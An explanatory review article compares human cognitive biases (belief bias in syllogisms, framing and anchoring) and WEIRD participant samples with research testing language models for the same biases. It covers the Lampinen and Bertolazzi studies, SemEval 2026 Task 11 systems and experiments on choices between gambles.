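# Human Cognitive Biases and Cultural Skew in Language Models

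## Cognitive biases, unrepresentative samples and how language models are trained

A large language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of mostly human writing to predict the next piece of a text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models. In recent years researchers have given the models questions that psychologists use on people, and the models have often made the same mistakes as people. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) found that models judge arguments more accurately when logic and common knowledge point to the same answer than when they conflict. Psychologists had found the same effect in students some forty years earlier.

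This is puzzling because a model trained to predict text is not told to reason logically or to make logical errors. It could have ended up without this weakness, or with weaknesses unlike any person's. Related research gives models survey questions and finds a cultural skew, meaning that a model's answers are closer to those of some populations, often Western and educated ones, than to those of others. Both lines of research borrow their methods from the study of people, and their results are hard to interpret without human results for comparison.

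### Two mistakes that people make

A cognitive bias is a systematic shift in judgement caused by something that should not affect the answer. Someone who errs at random in both directions is inaccurate but not biased.

One classic example concerns syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion. A syllogism is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. Suppose that no addictive things are cheap and that some cigarettes are cheap. It does not follow that some addictive things are not cigarettes, since every addictive thing could be an expensive cigarette. But most people say it does follow, and the conclusion is true in the real world. The premises do imply that some cigarettes are not addictive, since the cheap ones can't be, but that sounds false.

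Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, used arguments like these to set logic against belief. Each of 24 undergraduates at Plymouth Polytechnic in England read four passages that contained the premises and were written like short news articles, and judged one conclusion for each. They were instructed to assume that the passage was true and to answer "yes" only if the conclusion necessarily followed. Two further experiments varied the set-up. The table shows the share of participants who accepted each kind of conclusion.

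| Argument | Experiment 1 (24 people) | Experiment 2 (64 people) | Experiment 3 (32 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable conclusion | 92% | 86% | 91% |
| Valid, unbelievable conclusion | 46% | 62% | 53% |
| Invalid, believable conclusion | 92% | 66% | 67% |
| Invalid, unbelievable conclusion | 8% | 13% | 6% |

In the first experiment by Evans and colleagues, participants were right 92% of the time when the logically correct answer matched their beliefs and 27% of the time when it did not. In the second, the researchers dropped the news-style passage for one group and the request to explain their reasoning for another, and neither change made a detectable difference. In the third, they stressed logical necessity more in the instructions, but two thirds of the answers to invalid but believable arguments were still wrong.

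Logic still influenced participants, who accepted unbelievable conclusions far more often when the argument was valid. Belief therefore led to errors mostly on invalid arguments. The reason for this asymmetry is less clear. Evans and colleagues suggested that people may accept conclusions they agree with and check only the ones they dislike. Or people may have trouble understanding that a conclusion can be compatible with the premises without following from them. It is also possible that the unbelievable conclusions were not very unbelievable, since raters placed them, on average, only about one point below the middle of a seven-point scale.

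Psychologists call the general pattern a content effect, meaning that people's accuracy on problems with the same logical form depends on whether the subject matter agrees with what they know or believe. Belief bias is the content effect in judging arguments, where people accept believable conclusions as valid too often and unbelievable ones too rarely.

The other classic example concerns framing rather than logic. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia to imagine a disease that threatened to kill 600 Americans. One group of 152 chose between a programme that would save 200 people and a programme with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody, and 72% took the certain option. Another group of 155 read about the same programmes in terms of deaths.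 Under the first, 400 people would die, and under the second, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group took the certain option.

The framing effect is a change of choice when the same outcomes appear as gains instead of losses. For example, saving 200 of 600 people is the same outcome as letting 400 die, and a gamble with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving no one also saves 200 on average. Tversky and Kahneman explained the effect with a curve of subjective value that flattens out in both directions from a reference point. Each extra life counts for a little less, so saving 200 people for certain feels better than a one-third chance of saving 600, and 400 certain deaths feel worse than a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths. Tversky and Kahneman reported the same reversal in several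 other groups, including physicians.

Researchers who test language models often turn results like this into a signed bias score, which is positive when a model shifts the way people do, negative when it shifts the opposite way, and zero when it does not shift. One simple version is the share choosing the certain option in the "saved" wording minus the share choosing it in the "die" wording. The students score 72 − 22 = 50 points. A model that always picks the certain option and a model that picks at random both score zero, so the score is hard to interpret without the raw choices.

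### Which humans?

Students at three universities supplied nearly all the figures above, and psychologists have long relied on participants like these. In *The weirdest people in the world?*, Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010) called such samples WEIRD, for Western, Educated, Industrialised, Rich and Democratic. They cited a count of leading psychology journals in which 96% of participants came from Western industrialised countries, which have 12% of the world's population. They estimated that a random American undergraduate was more than 4,000 times as likely to take part in a study as a random person from outside the West.

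Narrow samples are mainly a problem if populations differ, so Henrich and colleagues reviewed studies that had compared populations. They concluded that WEIRD participants were frequent outliers. Their most striking case is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. For American undergraduates, one line had to be about a fifth longer before the two looked equal. This was the largest effect in any of 16 societies, while San foragers of the Kalahari saw no illusion.

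Their review also touches on both classic biases, the framing effect and belief bias, though on thinner evidence. In one comparison, people from industrialised societies avoided risk when they stood to gain money, while people from small-scale societies sought it. Henrich and colleagues suggested that avoiding risk over monetary gains, which is half of the framing effect, may be a recent, local habit. Norenzayan and colleagues (2002) reported in *Formal vs. Intuitive Reasoning* that European American students set intuition aside in favour of formal rules more than Chinese and Korean students did. In one of their experiments, Koreans made more errors than Americans on arguments with concrete content but no more on abstract ones. Whether that shows a cultural difference in belief bias is open to dispute, and Unsworth and Medin commented on the experiment in *Cultural Differences in Belief Bias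 Associated with Deductive Reasoning?*

Henrich and colleagues expected people in all societies to share much of their psychology, and objected only that WEIRD samples cannot show which parts are shared. Some of the differences between societies may also be more superficial than they seem. Baumard and Sperber (2010), in *Weird people, yes but also weird experiments?*, agreed with the criticism of the samples but argued that, in economic games at least, people from different places may simply understand the situation differently.

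Ten years later, little had changed in who took part in studies, according to *Psychology's WEIRD Problems*, a review by Sanches de Oliveira and Baggs (2023). They also object that most experiments resemble school tests, in which a researcher sets problems and a participant dutifully solves them. They cite a large replication project in which 97 of 100 published psychology studies had reported statistically significant results, but only 36 of the repeats did. The human result used in a comparison with a model may therefore fail to replicate, and may hold only for the population sampled. Lampinen and colleagues describe content effects as among the more robust findings, while some other well-known biases weaken or even reverse when the experimental design changes.

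The same criticism applies to claims about machines. In *Which Humans?*, Atari, Xue and colleagues ask which people a model resembles when AI developers or psychologists call it "human-like". Survey researchers can measure this with, for example, the opinion alignment score, which rates from 0 to 1 how close a model's spread of answers to a survey question is to a human group's. A model that always gives the most common American answer might still score poorly if Americans are split.

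A model's answers also depend on how a researcher asks. A default answer is what a model produces with no instruction about who it is, and a steered answer is what it produces when told to respond as a given person or group. A model whose default answers resemble those of people in one country might still imitate people from another country well on request, or it might produce a caricature.

### How developers build a language model

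In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of mostly human writing. Developers call the result a base model. Given a question, a base model may answer it or add more questions, because both are plausible ways for a document to continue.

Post-training covers everything after that. It includes instruction tuning, in which the model learns from example answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that human raters prefer or that pass an automatic check, such as whether a sum is correct. Some post-training teaches a model to write out a long chain of steps before it answers, which makes it a reasoning model. A conversational model has gone through post-training but answers without first writing out such a chain.

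These distinctions help trace the source of a bias. If a base model already shows belief bias, post-training cannot be its only source. If the bias appears only in the post-trained version, something in post-training brought it out. Results from a conversational model may not carry over to a reasoning model, which may work through the premises before answering.

Most bias studies test models one or more generations behind the newest, since designing an experiment, collecting human answers and publishing the work can easily take longer than the gap between releases. Lampinen and colleagues, for instance, tested Chinchilla, PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5, which newer models have since overtaken. Their results are still evidence about how text prediction can produce a bias, but they are weak evidence about how often a current system errs.

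### Four explanations for a human-like result

Suppose a model accepts a bad argument because its conclusion sounds true. This could have happened in at least four ways, and more than one may apply to the same model.

The most obvious explanation is that models copy biased human judgements from their training text. People praise poor arguments for conclusions they like, in print and online, and a model that predicts text well has to predict that praise too. If models copy biases this way, the biases would also depend on who wrote the text. Atari and colleagues cite a United Nations estimate that about 3.6 billion people had no internet access as of 2023, and point out that English dominates language technology. Models would therefore copy disproportionately from WEIRD writers.

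Convergence means that models and people arrive at the same habit separately, because it pays in a world where most statements they meet are believable. An invented example shows how it could pay. Say that 80% of the arguments a reader meets for believable conclusions are valid, against 20% of those for unbelievable conclusions, and that the reader can check an argument's logic but gets the check right only 70% of the time. The reader checks an argument with a believable conclusion, and the check comes out "invalid". The chance that the argument is valid after all is

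(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 0.63,

so the best bet is to accept it anyway. By the same sum, an unbelievable conclusion that passes the check has only a 37% chance of being valid, and the best bet is to reject it. In everyday reading this policy makes fewer mistakes than trusting the check alone. In an experiment like the one at Plymouth, where half of the believable conclusions are invalid by design, it shows up as belief bias. Lampinen and colleagues raise a possibility of this kind when they ask whether content effects could emerge from simple learning on natural data.

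Copying and convergence are both ways a model can inherit a pattern from text that people wrote. Copying requires text that contains examples of the bias, while convergence requires only text that describes a world where belief is a useful guide.

Post-training could also be responsible. The people who write example answers and rate replies have their own biases and culture, and a company's rules about acceptable output add more. Post-training can make a model more or less like people. Atari and colleagues note that training a model to avoid harmful speech may make it less like people, who do produce such speech, and that societies disagree about what counts as harmful.

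Finally, the result may be an artefact of the particular questions or the scoring rather than a general habit of the model. The 600-lives problem and its percentages appear in many books and articles, so a model that gives the usual human answer may only be completing a familiar passage. Lampinen and colleagues guarded against this by writing new problems and collecting human answers to them. Other artefacts are harder to rule out, such as a preference for whichever option comes first.

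Some people expect deep learning, the technique behind language models, to extend what it has learned to new situations much as a human would, and others expect it to do so in alien ways. Convergence would lend some support to the first view, because the model and humans would have drawn the same lesson from similar experience. The other three explanations are compatible with a model that gives human answers to familiar questions and very strange answers to unfamiliar ones.

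## Logic puzzles with believable and unbelievable content

Lampinen and colleagues wrote new problems based on psychologists' designs, to keep memorised answers from affecting the comparison. They kept the logical form fixed and varied the content. Some problems agreed with common knowledge (ants are smaller than whales), some reversed it (whales are smaller than ants), and some used invented words (kleegs are smaller than feps), about which neither people nor models should have strong expectations.

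The first version of their study, from 2022, tested only models. For the 2024 version, they recruited people and adapted the problems so that people and models could read the same text with the same instructions. The human comparison therefore comes from the same problems rather than from experiments that other researchers had run decades earlier on different material.

### Sizes, syllogisms and cards

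In the easiest task, a participant reads the start of a sentence, such as "If puddles are bigger than seas, then...", and chooses between two endings. "Seas are smaller than puddles" follows logically but is false in the real world, while "seas are bigger than puddles" is true but does not follow.

The syllogism task resembles the one used at Plymouth. Suppose that all students read and that some people who read also write essays. It does not follow that some students write essays, since the essay writers might all be non-students. People often accept this argument anyway. They are much less likely to accept an argument of the same form whose conclusion is that some students are professors.

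The hardest task is the Wason selection task, which the psychologist P. C. Wason published in 1968. A participant sees four cards showing D, F, 3 and 7, and is told the rule that if a card has a D on one side, it has a 3 on the other. The participant must choose which cards to turn over to find out whether the rule holds. The correct choice is D and 7, because the rule is false if the D has anything but a 3 on its back or if the 7 has a D on its back. Turning over the 3 doesn't help, because the rule allows other letters to go with a 3. Most of Wason's participants chose the D, but they were much more likely to add the 3 than the 7.

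The same problem becomes easier when the rule is familiar. For example, each card can stand for a person in a bar, with their drink on one side and their age on the other, and the rule can be that anyone drinking alcohol must be 21 or older. The cards show beer, soda, 25 and 16. Many more people see that they have to check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old, although the logic has not changed. The abstract version is hard even for people trained in logic. Lampinen and colleagues cite a study in which neither mathematics undergraduates nor academic mathematicians reached 50% on it.

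In their own card problems, a realistic rule might be that travellers leaving the US must have shown a passport. The arbitrary rules linked unrelated things, such as plural words and positive emotions. Everyone had to choose exactly two of the four cards, so a random guess had a one in six chance of being right.

In 2023, the researchers recruited 625 native English speakers in the UK through an online platform and gave each person one problem from each task. Scores on the card task were so low that the researchers recruited another 360 people and offered a bonus of 50 pence for a correct card answer. The bonus made no detectable difference.

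They tested three base models (Chinchilla and two sizes of PaLM 2) and two instruction-tuned models (Flan-PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5). Flan-PaLM 2 is the instruction-tuned version of the larger PaLM 2, so comparing those two shows what instruction tuning changed.

A language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text, and the researchers compared the probabilities of the permitted answers instead of having the models write answers out. Some answers are likely phrases in almost any context, so for syllogisms and cards they picked the answer whose probability the question raised most, compared with a baseline text. For the size comparisons they used the plain probabilities, because the believable ending is also the likelier phrase and the correction would have removed the bias they wanted to measure.

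### What matched the human answers

People and models got most of the simple inferences right, and the researchers detected no effect of content on accuracy in either group. But Chinchilla's answers depended heavily on whether the content was believable until the researchers gave it instructions or a few solved examples.

On syllogisms, people and all five models showed the belief bias that Evans and colleagues had found. They were more accurate when believability and logic agreed, mostly because they called arguments with believable conclusions valid whether or not they were. When the conclusion was unbelievable, people and the stronger models paid more attention to the logic. This asymmetry, also seen in the Plymouth students, was statistically clear in the human sample and in the larger PaLM 2, Flan-PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5. Chinchilla and the smaller PaLM 2 did not show it, because they judged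 arguments largely by believability in both cases.

On the card task, realistic rules helped people and all five models, though the advantage fell just short of statistical significance for the smaller PaLM 2 and Flan-PaLM 2.

Lampinen and colleagues also found that, within the same type of problem, models tended to get wrong the same syllogisms and size comparisons that people did. Models were also more confident, measured as the gap in probability between their top answer and the runner-up, on problems that people answered faster. This held after controlling for the type of problem and whether the answer was correct. Both relationships are statistically reliable but weak. By a standard conversion, the published test statistics correspond to correlations of roughly 0.1 to 0.25 in magnitude. Noise may account for part of this weakness, since each person answered only one problem per task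 and the human figure for any single problem must rest on few answers.

The content effects remained when the researchers dropped the instructions. Without the probability correction, several models called every syllogism valid, but the models that still gave varied answers showed the effects as before. Solved examples raised accuracy a little but did not remove the effects. Instruction tuning made no consistent difference, and Flan-PaLM 2 behaved much like its base model.

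### Where models and people differed

Humans and models differed most clearly on the card problem. As a group, the human participants did no better than chance. Only the slowest 15%, who spent more than 80 seconds on the problem, beat chance, and only with realistic rules. The models were generally more accurate than people and benefited more from realistic content.

People and models also made different mistakes. People tended to pick the two cards that the rule mentions (D and 3 in Wason's version), an error called matching bias. They also often picked both cards for the same half of the rule. Models made both errors less often, but more often chose a card on which the "if" half of the rule is false, like the soda drinker, who cannot break the rule at any age. Some of this difference may come from the scoring, because the models' errors looked more human in some cases without the probability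 correction. People also clicked on cards one at a time and could change their minds, while a model had to produce both choices at once.

In another mismatch, the PaLM 2 models did about as well on some nonsense rules as on realistic ones, and several models beat people on the nonsense rules. This is not strong evidence of abstract ability. The nonsense cards had either more or less of an invented property, such as "bem", and matching such a card to the rule may be more direct than deciding whether "shoes" is a plural word.

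Some psychologists have attributed the advantage of the drinking-age rule to an evolved human ability to reason about social obligations and cheating. Lampinen and colleagues point out that this explanation covers only the card task. They suggest that a more general account may be possible, since models show content effects on several tasks without any human-specific mechanisms. This argument has some force but isn't decisive, because models learned from text by people who have whatever abilities evolution gave them, and people presumably write more sensibly about drinking ages than about vowels on cards.

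### What the new problems rule out

Because nobody had published these problems before, the human-like pattern must come from something more general than memorised answers. The three base models also show this pattern, so post-training cannot be its only source.

These puzzles cannot show much about where the bias came from. A model would accept the argument about essays and reject the one about professors whether it had copied belief bias or converged on it. Lampinen and colleagues leave both possibilities open and propose experiments that change the training data. Finding the cause requires such experiments or interventions inside a model, since more puzzles of the same kind would only measure the bias more precisely.

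The human sample is limited too. The study shows that models resemble British native English speakers who do paid tasks online. Norenzayan and colleagues' Korean and American results suggest that the relative weight people give to belief and logic varies across cultures. If so, a model could match this sample better or worse than it matches other groups, and the study's data would not show which.

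### A score for the content effect

Comparing many models calls for one number. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, proposed a signed bias score for the content effect. They sort syllogisms into four groups, by whether the argument is valid and whether its conclusion is plausible, which in their usage means true in the real world. Then they compute

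content effect = ½ × [(accuracy on valid, plausible − accuracy on valid, implausible) + (accuracy on invalid, implausible − accuracy on invalid, plausible)].

Each bracket measures how much it helps when belief and logic agree. The score is 1 if plausibility alone decides the answers, 0 if plausibility makes no difference, and negative if a model leans against belief.

One example is Qwen2.5-32B, a conversational model from the Chinese company Alibaba, when the prompt allows only the answers "valid" and "invalid". It correctly judged 100% of the valid arguments with plausible conclusions but only 60.92% of the valid ones with implausible conclusions, a gap of 39.08 points. On invalid arguments, it was right 98.04% of the time when the conclusion was implausible and 67.50% when it was plausible, a gap of 30.54 points. The two gaps average 34.81 points, which gives a score of 0.348.

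In the first experiment by Evans and colleagues, the Plymouth students' gap was 46 points on valid arguments and 84 on invalid ones, averaging 0.65. The averages in the second and third experiments were about 0.39 and 0.50. So Qwen2.5-32B, when answering directly, had a slightly weaker belief bias than the students, but the problems and instructions differed, so a close comparison would be unwise.

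Bertolazzi and colleagues built their test from all 64 possible pairs of premises, filled with ten sets of nested categories such as labradors, dogs and canines. They ran ten post-trained models on 384 of the resulting syllogisms. Each model answered once with a single word and once after being told to think step by step. In the table, the number in a model's name is its size in billions of parameters, the values adjusted during training.

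| Model | Content effect, one-word answer | Content effect, written-out reasoning | Accuracy, one-word answer | Accuracy, written-out reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.418 | 0.147 | 75.7% | 89.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.361 | 0.072 | 77.5% | 94.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.348 | 0.095 | 81.6% | 94.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.213 | 0.104 | 81.0% | 89.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.129 | −0.006 | 86.7% | 94.7% |
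| Gemma 3 27B | 0.182 | 0.021 | 87.3% | 97.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.194 | 0.003 | 80.6% | 97.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.218 | 0.014 | 86.0% | 96.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.213 | 0.017 | 86.5% | 98.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.063 | 0.064 | 90.9% | 95.6% |

Every model showed the effect when it had to answer in one word, and in nine of the ten it fell sharply when the model wrote out its reasoning. In the paper's main comparison, Qwen2.5-32B drops from 0.348 to 0.096 and Qwen3-14B from 0.213 to 0.014. (The full list has 0.095 and 0.017 for the same two models, a discrepancy that hardly matters, since the percentages in that list work out at six wrong answers in 384 for Qwen3-14B.)

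The one exception was Qwen3-32B, which, like the other Qwen3 models, is a reasoning model. It started with the smallest effect and did not improve. Even with written-out reasoning, it rejected about one in eight of the valid arguments that had false conclusions, while making almost no errors on the other three groups. Bertolazzi and colleagues had told the Qwen3 models to keep their reasoning short to save computing power. Longer reasoning might have prevented some of these errors, but the researchers didn't test that.

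People also do better on such problems when they take their time. Psychologists often explain belief bias by two modes of thought, a quick intuitive one and a slow analytical one that can overrule it. Lampinen and colleagues are wary of describing language models as having two separate systems, because a single network in their tests gave both biased and logical answers, depending on the task and the prompt. Written-out reasoning fits that view, since the same network goes through more steps before answering.

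### The bias in newer models leans the other way

A single score can hide which arguments produce the errors. In all three Plymouth experiments, belief made a bigger difference on invalid arguments than on valid ones. But in the accuracies that Bertolazzi and colleagues list for one-word answers, belief made a bigger difference on valid arguments in nine of the ten models, and an equal difference on both in the other, Qwen3-32B. The most extreme model, Qwen2.5-7B, recognised every valid argument with a true conclusion but only 29% of those with a false one. It still rejected 81% of the invalid arguments with true conclusions.

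These models mostly erred by rejecting valid arguments for false conclusions, whereas people mostly erred by accepting invalid arguments for true ones. Both errors count as belief bias and yield a positive score, so the score alone makes the models look more like people than they are. Lampinen and colleagues found a closer resemblance in the larger PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5, which erred in the same direction as people.

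The choice of problems may explain part of the reversal. Bertolazzi's set covers all 64 premise pairs, and many of its invalid arguments may be easy to dismiss, whereas the Plymouth experiments used only a few forms. Nobody gave Bertolazzi's problems to people, so it is unclear whether human participants would have shown the usual pattern on them. A matched human sample would have answered this, but the later study gave that up to test more models on a more systematic set of arguments.

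### Twelve languages and a different yardstick

Nearly all of this evidence is in English. In early 2026, SemEval, a workshop series in which research teams build systems for shared tests, extended it to other languages with Task 11, a contest on syllogisms. A typical problem has the premises that not all canines are fish and that no fish are mammals, and the conclusion that every canine is a mammal. The conclusion is true but the argument is invalid, so the correct response is "false". Two of the contest's four parts used only English. The other two covered twelve languages, including Chinese, Russian, Swahili, Bengali and Telugu, although the organisers supplied training examples only in English. One English part and one multilingual part also included irrelevant premises, and teams had to identify the relevant ones.

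The organisers' measure of the content effect differs from the score that Bertolazzi and colleagues use. The organisers average two components, in percentage points. The first compares accuracy on plausible and implausible arguments, separately for valid and invalid ones. The second compares accuracy on valid and invalid arguments, separately for plausible and implausible ones. The figures that teams report are consistent with a measure that uses the absolute value of each difference.

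The two methods agree for a model whose errors all follow belief. Qwen2.5-32B would get 34.8 points on the Task 11 measure, equivalent to its 0.348 by the Bertolazzi formula. The methods differ when a system favors one answer regardless of content. A program that always answers "valid" gets every valid argument right and every invalid one wrong. It scores 0 by the Bertolazzi formula, which is correct because belief has no effect on its answers, but 50 on the Task 11 measure.

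*FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (Akinfaderin and Diallo, 2026) describes one system in which a language model translates each syllogism into symbols and Z3, a program for checking logical formulas, decides whether it is valid. Z3 handles only symbols, so believability cannot affect its result. But the translations contained mistakes, which nearly always make a valid argument invalid, so the system labeled far too many arguments invalid. It scored 26.3 on the Task 11 measure, worse than any of the language models tested alone.

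| System | Average gap due to belief (Bertolazzi formula, in points) | Task 11 content effect |
|---|---|---|
| Program that always answers "valid" | 0 | 50 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, one-word answers | 34.8 | 34.8 |
| Translation into symbols, then Z3 | −2.1 | 26.3 |
| Majority vote of five language-model set-ups | 0.8 | 3.4 |

The last row of the table is a majority vote of five combinations of model and prompt, drawn from two versions of Meta's Llama 4 and Qwen3-32B. Applying the Bertolazzi formula to the accuracies Akinfaderin and Diallo report for the vote gives an average belief gap of under one point. Most of the vote's content effect, as the contest measures it, comes from a slight tendency to answer "valid". A Task 11 content effect of 3 or 4 is therefore weak evidence of belief bias, and the four accuracies should be checked before a large one is called human-like.

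Teams had good reason to drive the number down whatever it measured. According to *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), the final ranking used

combined score = accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + content effect)).

A content effect of one point divides the accuracy by about 1.7, so a system with that effect and 99% accuracy would score only 58 out of 100.

### Current models on the contest problems

Google's Gemini 3 Flash did well on the English problems without special help. Muhamad, Lopo and colleagues (2026) report the following results in *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11*.

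| Problems | Accuracy on validity | Task 11 content effect |
|---|---|---|
| English | 98.4% | 2.1 |
| English, with irrelevant premises | 95.8% | 5.0 |
| Twelve languages | 96.9% | 4.2 |
| Twelve languages, with irrelevant premises | 87.0% | 7.3 |

The content effect doubled between the English and the multilingual problems, which Muhamad and colleagues take as a sign that the model's reasoning degrades outside English. But there were too few errors to support much of a conclusion. In the multilingual set, the model made about six errors across six languages, and in all but one, a case in Bengali, it rejected a valid argument. In English, two errors were acceptances of plausible but invalid conclusions, which looks like ordinary belief bias. Two more involved phrases like "a number of", which have nothing to do with belief. The errors also changed from run to run. The drop to 87% with irrelevant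 premises in twelve languages is a much larger effect, and it suggests that irrelevant premises hurt the model's performance more than implausible content does.

Results also depended on how teams posed the question. In an early comparison on raw English text, Muhamad and colleagues measured 92.1% accuracy and a content effect of 10.6. Akinfaderin and Diallo tested twelve combinations of three models and four prompts on a sample of 200 problems. The content effect ranged from 3.5 to 13.7, while accuracy ranged only from about 80% to 89%.

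Asking for reasoning did not always reduce the content effect. For Llama 4 Maverick, the effect rose from 3.8 with plain solved examples to 10.1 when the examples included step-by-step reasoning, even though one of them warned about believable but invalid arguments. A brief request to identify the logical structure first had the lowest average effect, 5.2. With a sample of 200, some of these differences will be due to chance, but they are a reason not to assume that step-by-step prompting always reduces the effect, as it did for Bertolazzi and colleagues.

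Several teams got perfect or near-perfect results by taking the judgement of validity away from the model. Muhamad and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash rewrite each argument in a standard form, with letters in place of the subject matter, and used a short program to look up whether that form is valid. For other languages, they first had the model translate the logical words into English. The system got every validity problem right in English and in all twelve languages, with a content effect of zero. Fu, He and colleagues (2026), in *YNJTC at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, also converted the arguments and looked them up among the 24 classically valid forms, and they report a perfect combined score. These results show that a language model can often extract the logical form of an argument whose conclusion is absurd, but not that it would judge the argument correctly by itself.

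Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *dutirshlee at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, instead trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 further on syllogisms with abstract placeholders in place of real things. It then reached 96.3% accuracy on English problems. Without this training, the same model scored 76% when giving one-word answers to the problems that Bertolazzi and colleagues used. The two sets of problems differ, so the comparison is rough, but a small model can evidently learn more of the logical forms when its training doesn't reward relying on content.

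### Errors that have nothing to do with belief

Some mistakes on syllogisms come from the form of the argument. In *A systematic comparison of syllogistic reasoning in humans and language models*, Eisape and colleagues (2024) found systematic errors even in the largest PaLM 2 models. According to Akinfaderin and Diallo's summary, one of these was a sensitivity to the order of the terms, which, like subject matter, should not affect validity. A study that varied only believability would miss this bias, or might mistake it for a content effect if order and content were correlated in its problems.

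*Immediate Inference* (2026) traces part of the problem to a simpler skill, drawing a conclusion from a single premise. "No cats are dogs" implies that no dogs are cats, but "all cats are animals" does not imply that all animals are cats. According to the paper, even state-of-the-art models fail systematically at such steps, handling words like "all", "some" and "not" inconsistently, and performance on these steps correlates very closely with performance across reasoning benchmarks. A model that handles "some" inconsistently may rely more on plausibility when it judges a syllogism. Belief bias would then be partly a fallback for weak logic, and it should shrink as the logic improves, as it did for most models in the Bertolazzi study when they wrote out their reasoning.

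No one seems to have published a measurement of the content effect yet for the largest reasoning models released in 2026. Judging by Qwen3-14B and Gemini 3 Flash, they would probably make too few errors on plain three-line syllogisms for us to learn much about bias. Longer arguments with irrelevant premises, in languages other than English, would be a more informative test.

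## Choices that change with wording: framing, anchoring and omission

Researchers can mark an answer about a syllogism right or wrong, but many other classic biases concern choices and estimates with no agreed right answer. These biases show up only when an irrelevant change in wording changes the response. In an early test of this kind on a language model, Binz and Schulz (2023) gave GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, short scenarios and other tasks from cognitive psychology. According to Chandramouli and Gernand's (2026) summary in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, GPT-3 behaved like people on several of the tasks and showed a framing effect on the classic scenarios.

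Hagendorff and colleagues (2023) tested models on trick questions. Some contained a false premise, such as asking how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. Others had a tempting wrong answer. For example, if a bat and a ball cost £1.10 together and the bat costs £1 more than the ball, the ball costs 5 pence, but most people first think of 10 pence. Such errors appeared as models grew larger, then mostly disappeared in ChatGPT. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) interprets this as an early sign that post-training changes which biases a model has.

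### Scoring an anchoring item

Anchoring happens when a number someone has just seen pulls their next estimate toward it, even if the number is irrelevant. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) ran a set of 30,000 tests covering 30 biases, including anchoring, on 20 models. Each test presents a management decision in a control version and in a treatment version that adds the biasing detail. The model picks an answer from a numbered scale.

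An invented item in this format could ask what share of a budget a manager should spend on training, with 11 options from 0% to 100%. In the treatment version, the manager must first say whether the share should be above or below 80%. Suppose a model's ten answers average option 5 (40%) in the control version and option 7 (60%) in the treatment version. Kraishan, who used items from this benchmark, would score the result as

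s = k × (μT − μC) / (n − 1) = 1 × (7 − 5) / 10 = 0.2.

Here μC and μT are the average option numbers in the control and treatment versions, and n is the number of options. The factor k is 1 or −1, whichever makes the score positive when the answers shift in the same direction as people's do. With an anchor of 10%, k would be −1, so a drop in the answers would again give a positive score.

A researcher can measure how easily a model is swayed in either direction by averaging the absolute values of its bias scores. This average doesn't show whether the model errs in the same direction as people. It also slightly overstates the bias, because scores based on ten answers vary by chance, and without the sign every chance difference counts as bias.

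### Gambles with a calculable best answer

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave 20 models and 360 people in the United States the same choices between gambles. They wrote three pairs that resemble classic problems without copying them, to make memorised answers less likely. They varied the order of the two options, whether the payoffs were gains or losses, and whether the model had to explain its choice. Some versions stated the odds, while others showed a list of past results, such as 15 payments of $100 and 5 of nothing.

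The researchers measured the correlation between people's and models' choices across all these versions. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of choices rise and fall together, and 0 means that they are unrelated. The researchers also compared both people and models with an imaginary payoff maximiser, which always takes the option with the higher average payoff. For instance, it would choose a 70% chance of $100 over a sure $60, because the gamble pays $70 on average.

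Among the most advanced models, the reasoning models GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro correlated with the payoff maximiser at 0.86 or more, while the conversational models GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed below 0.5. Changing the order, the framing or the request for an explanation had a large effect on the conversational models but little effect on the reasoning models.

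Neither the reasoning models nor the conversational ones behaved much like people. The highest correlation between any of these seven models and the human participants was 0.42, for Claude Haiku 4.5, and the reasoning models were further from people than the conversational ones. The correlation between people and the payoff maximiser was only 0.14, but Ge and colleagues think this is probably because the study used gambles on which people depart most from maximising. Other gambles might therefore have shown smaller differences between people and reasoning models.

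Ge and colleagues also report that gain or loss framing influenced people less than it influenced conversational models. This looks like a surprising reversal of the classic finding, but they measured something different. Their formula only makes sense if the loss version turns every payoff into an equal loss. A payoff maximiser who prefers a 70% chance of winning $100 to a sure $60 should then prefer a sure loss of $60 to a 70% chance of losing $100. The score is

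frame consistency = 1 − average of |p(gain) − (1 − p(loss))|,

where p is the share of choices that go to a particular option. It is highest when choices reverse between gains and losses. Tversky and Kahneman's students, whose certain choices fell from 72% to 22%, would score 1 − |0.72 − 0.78| = 0.94, which is almost perfect consistency, while a model that took the certain option every time would score 0. So the result doesn't show that people are less swayed than conversational models by the wording of the 600-lives problem.

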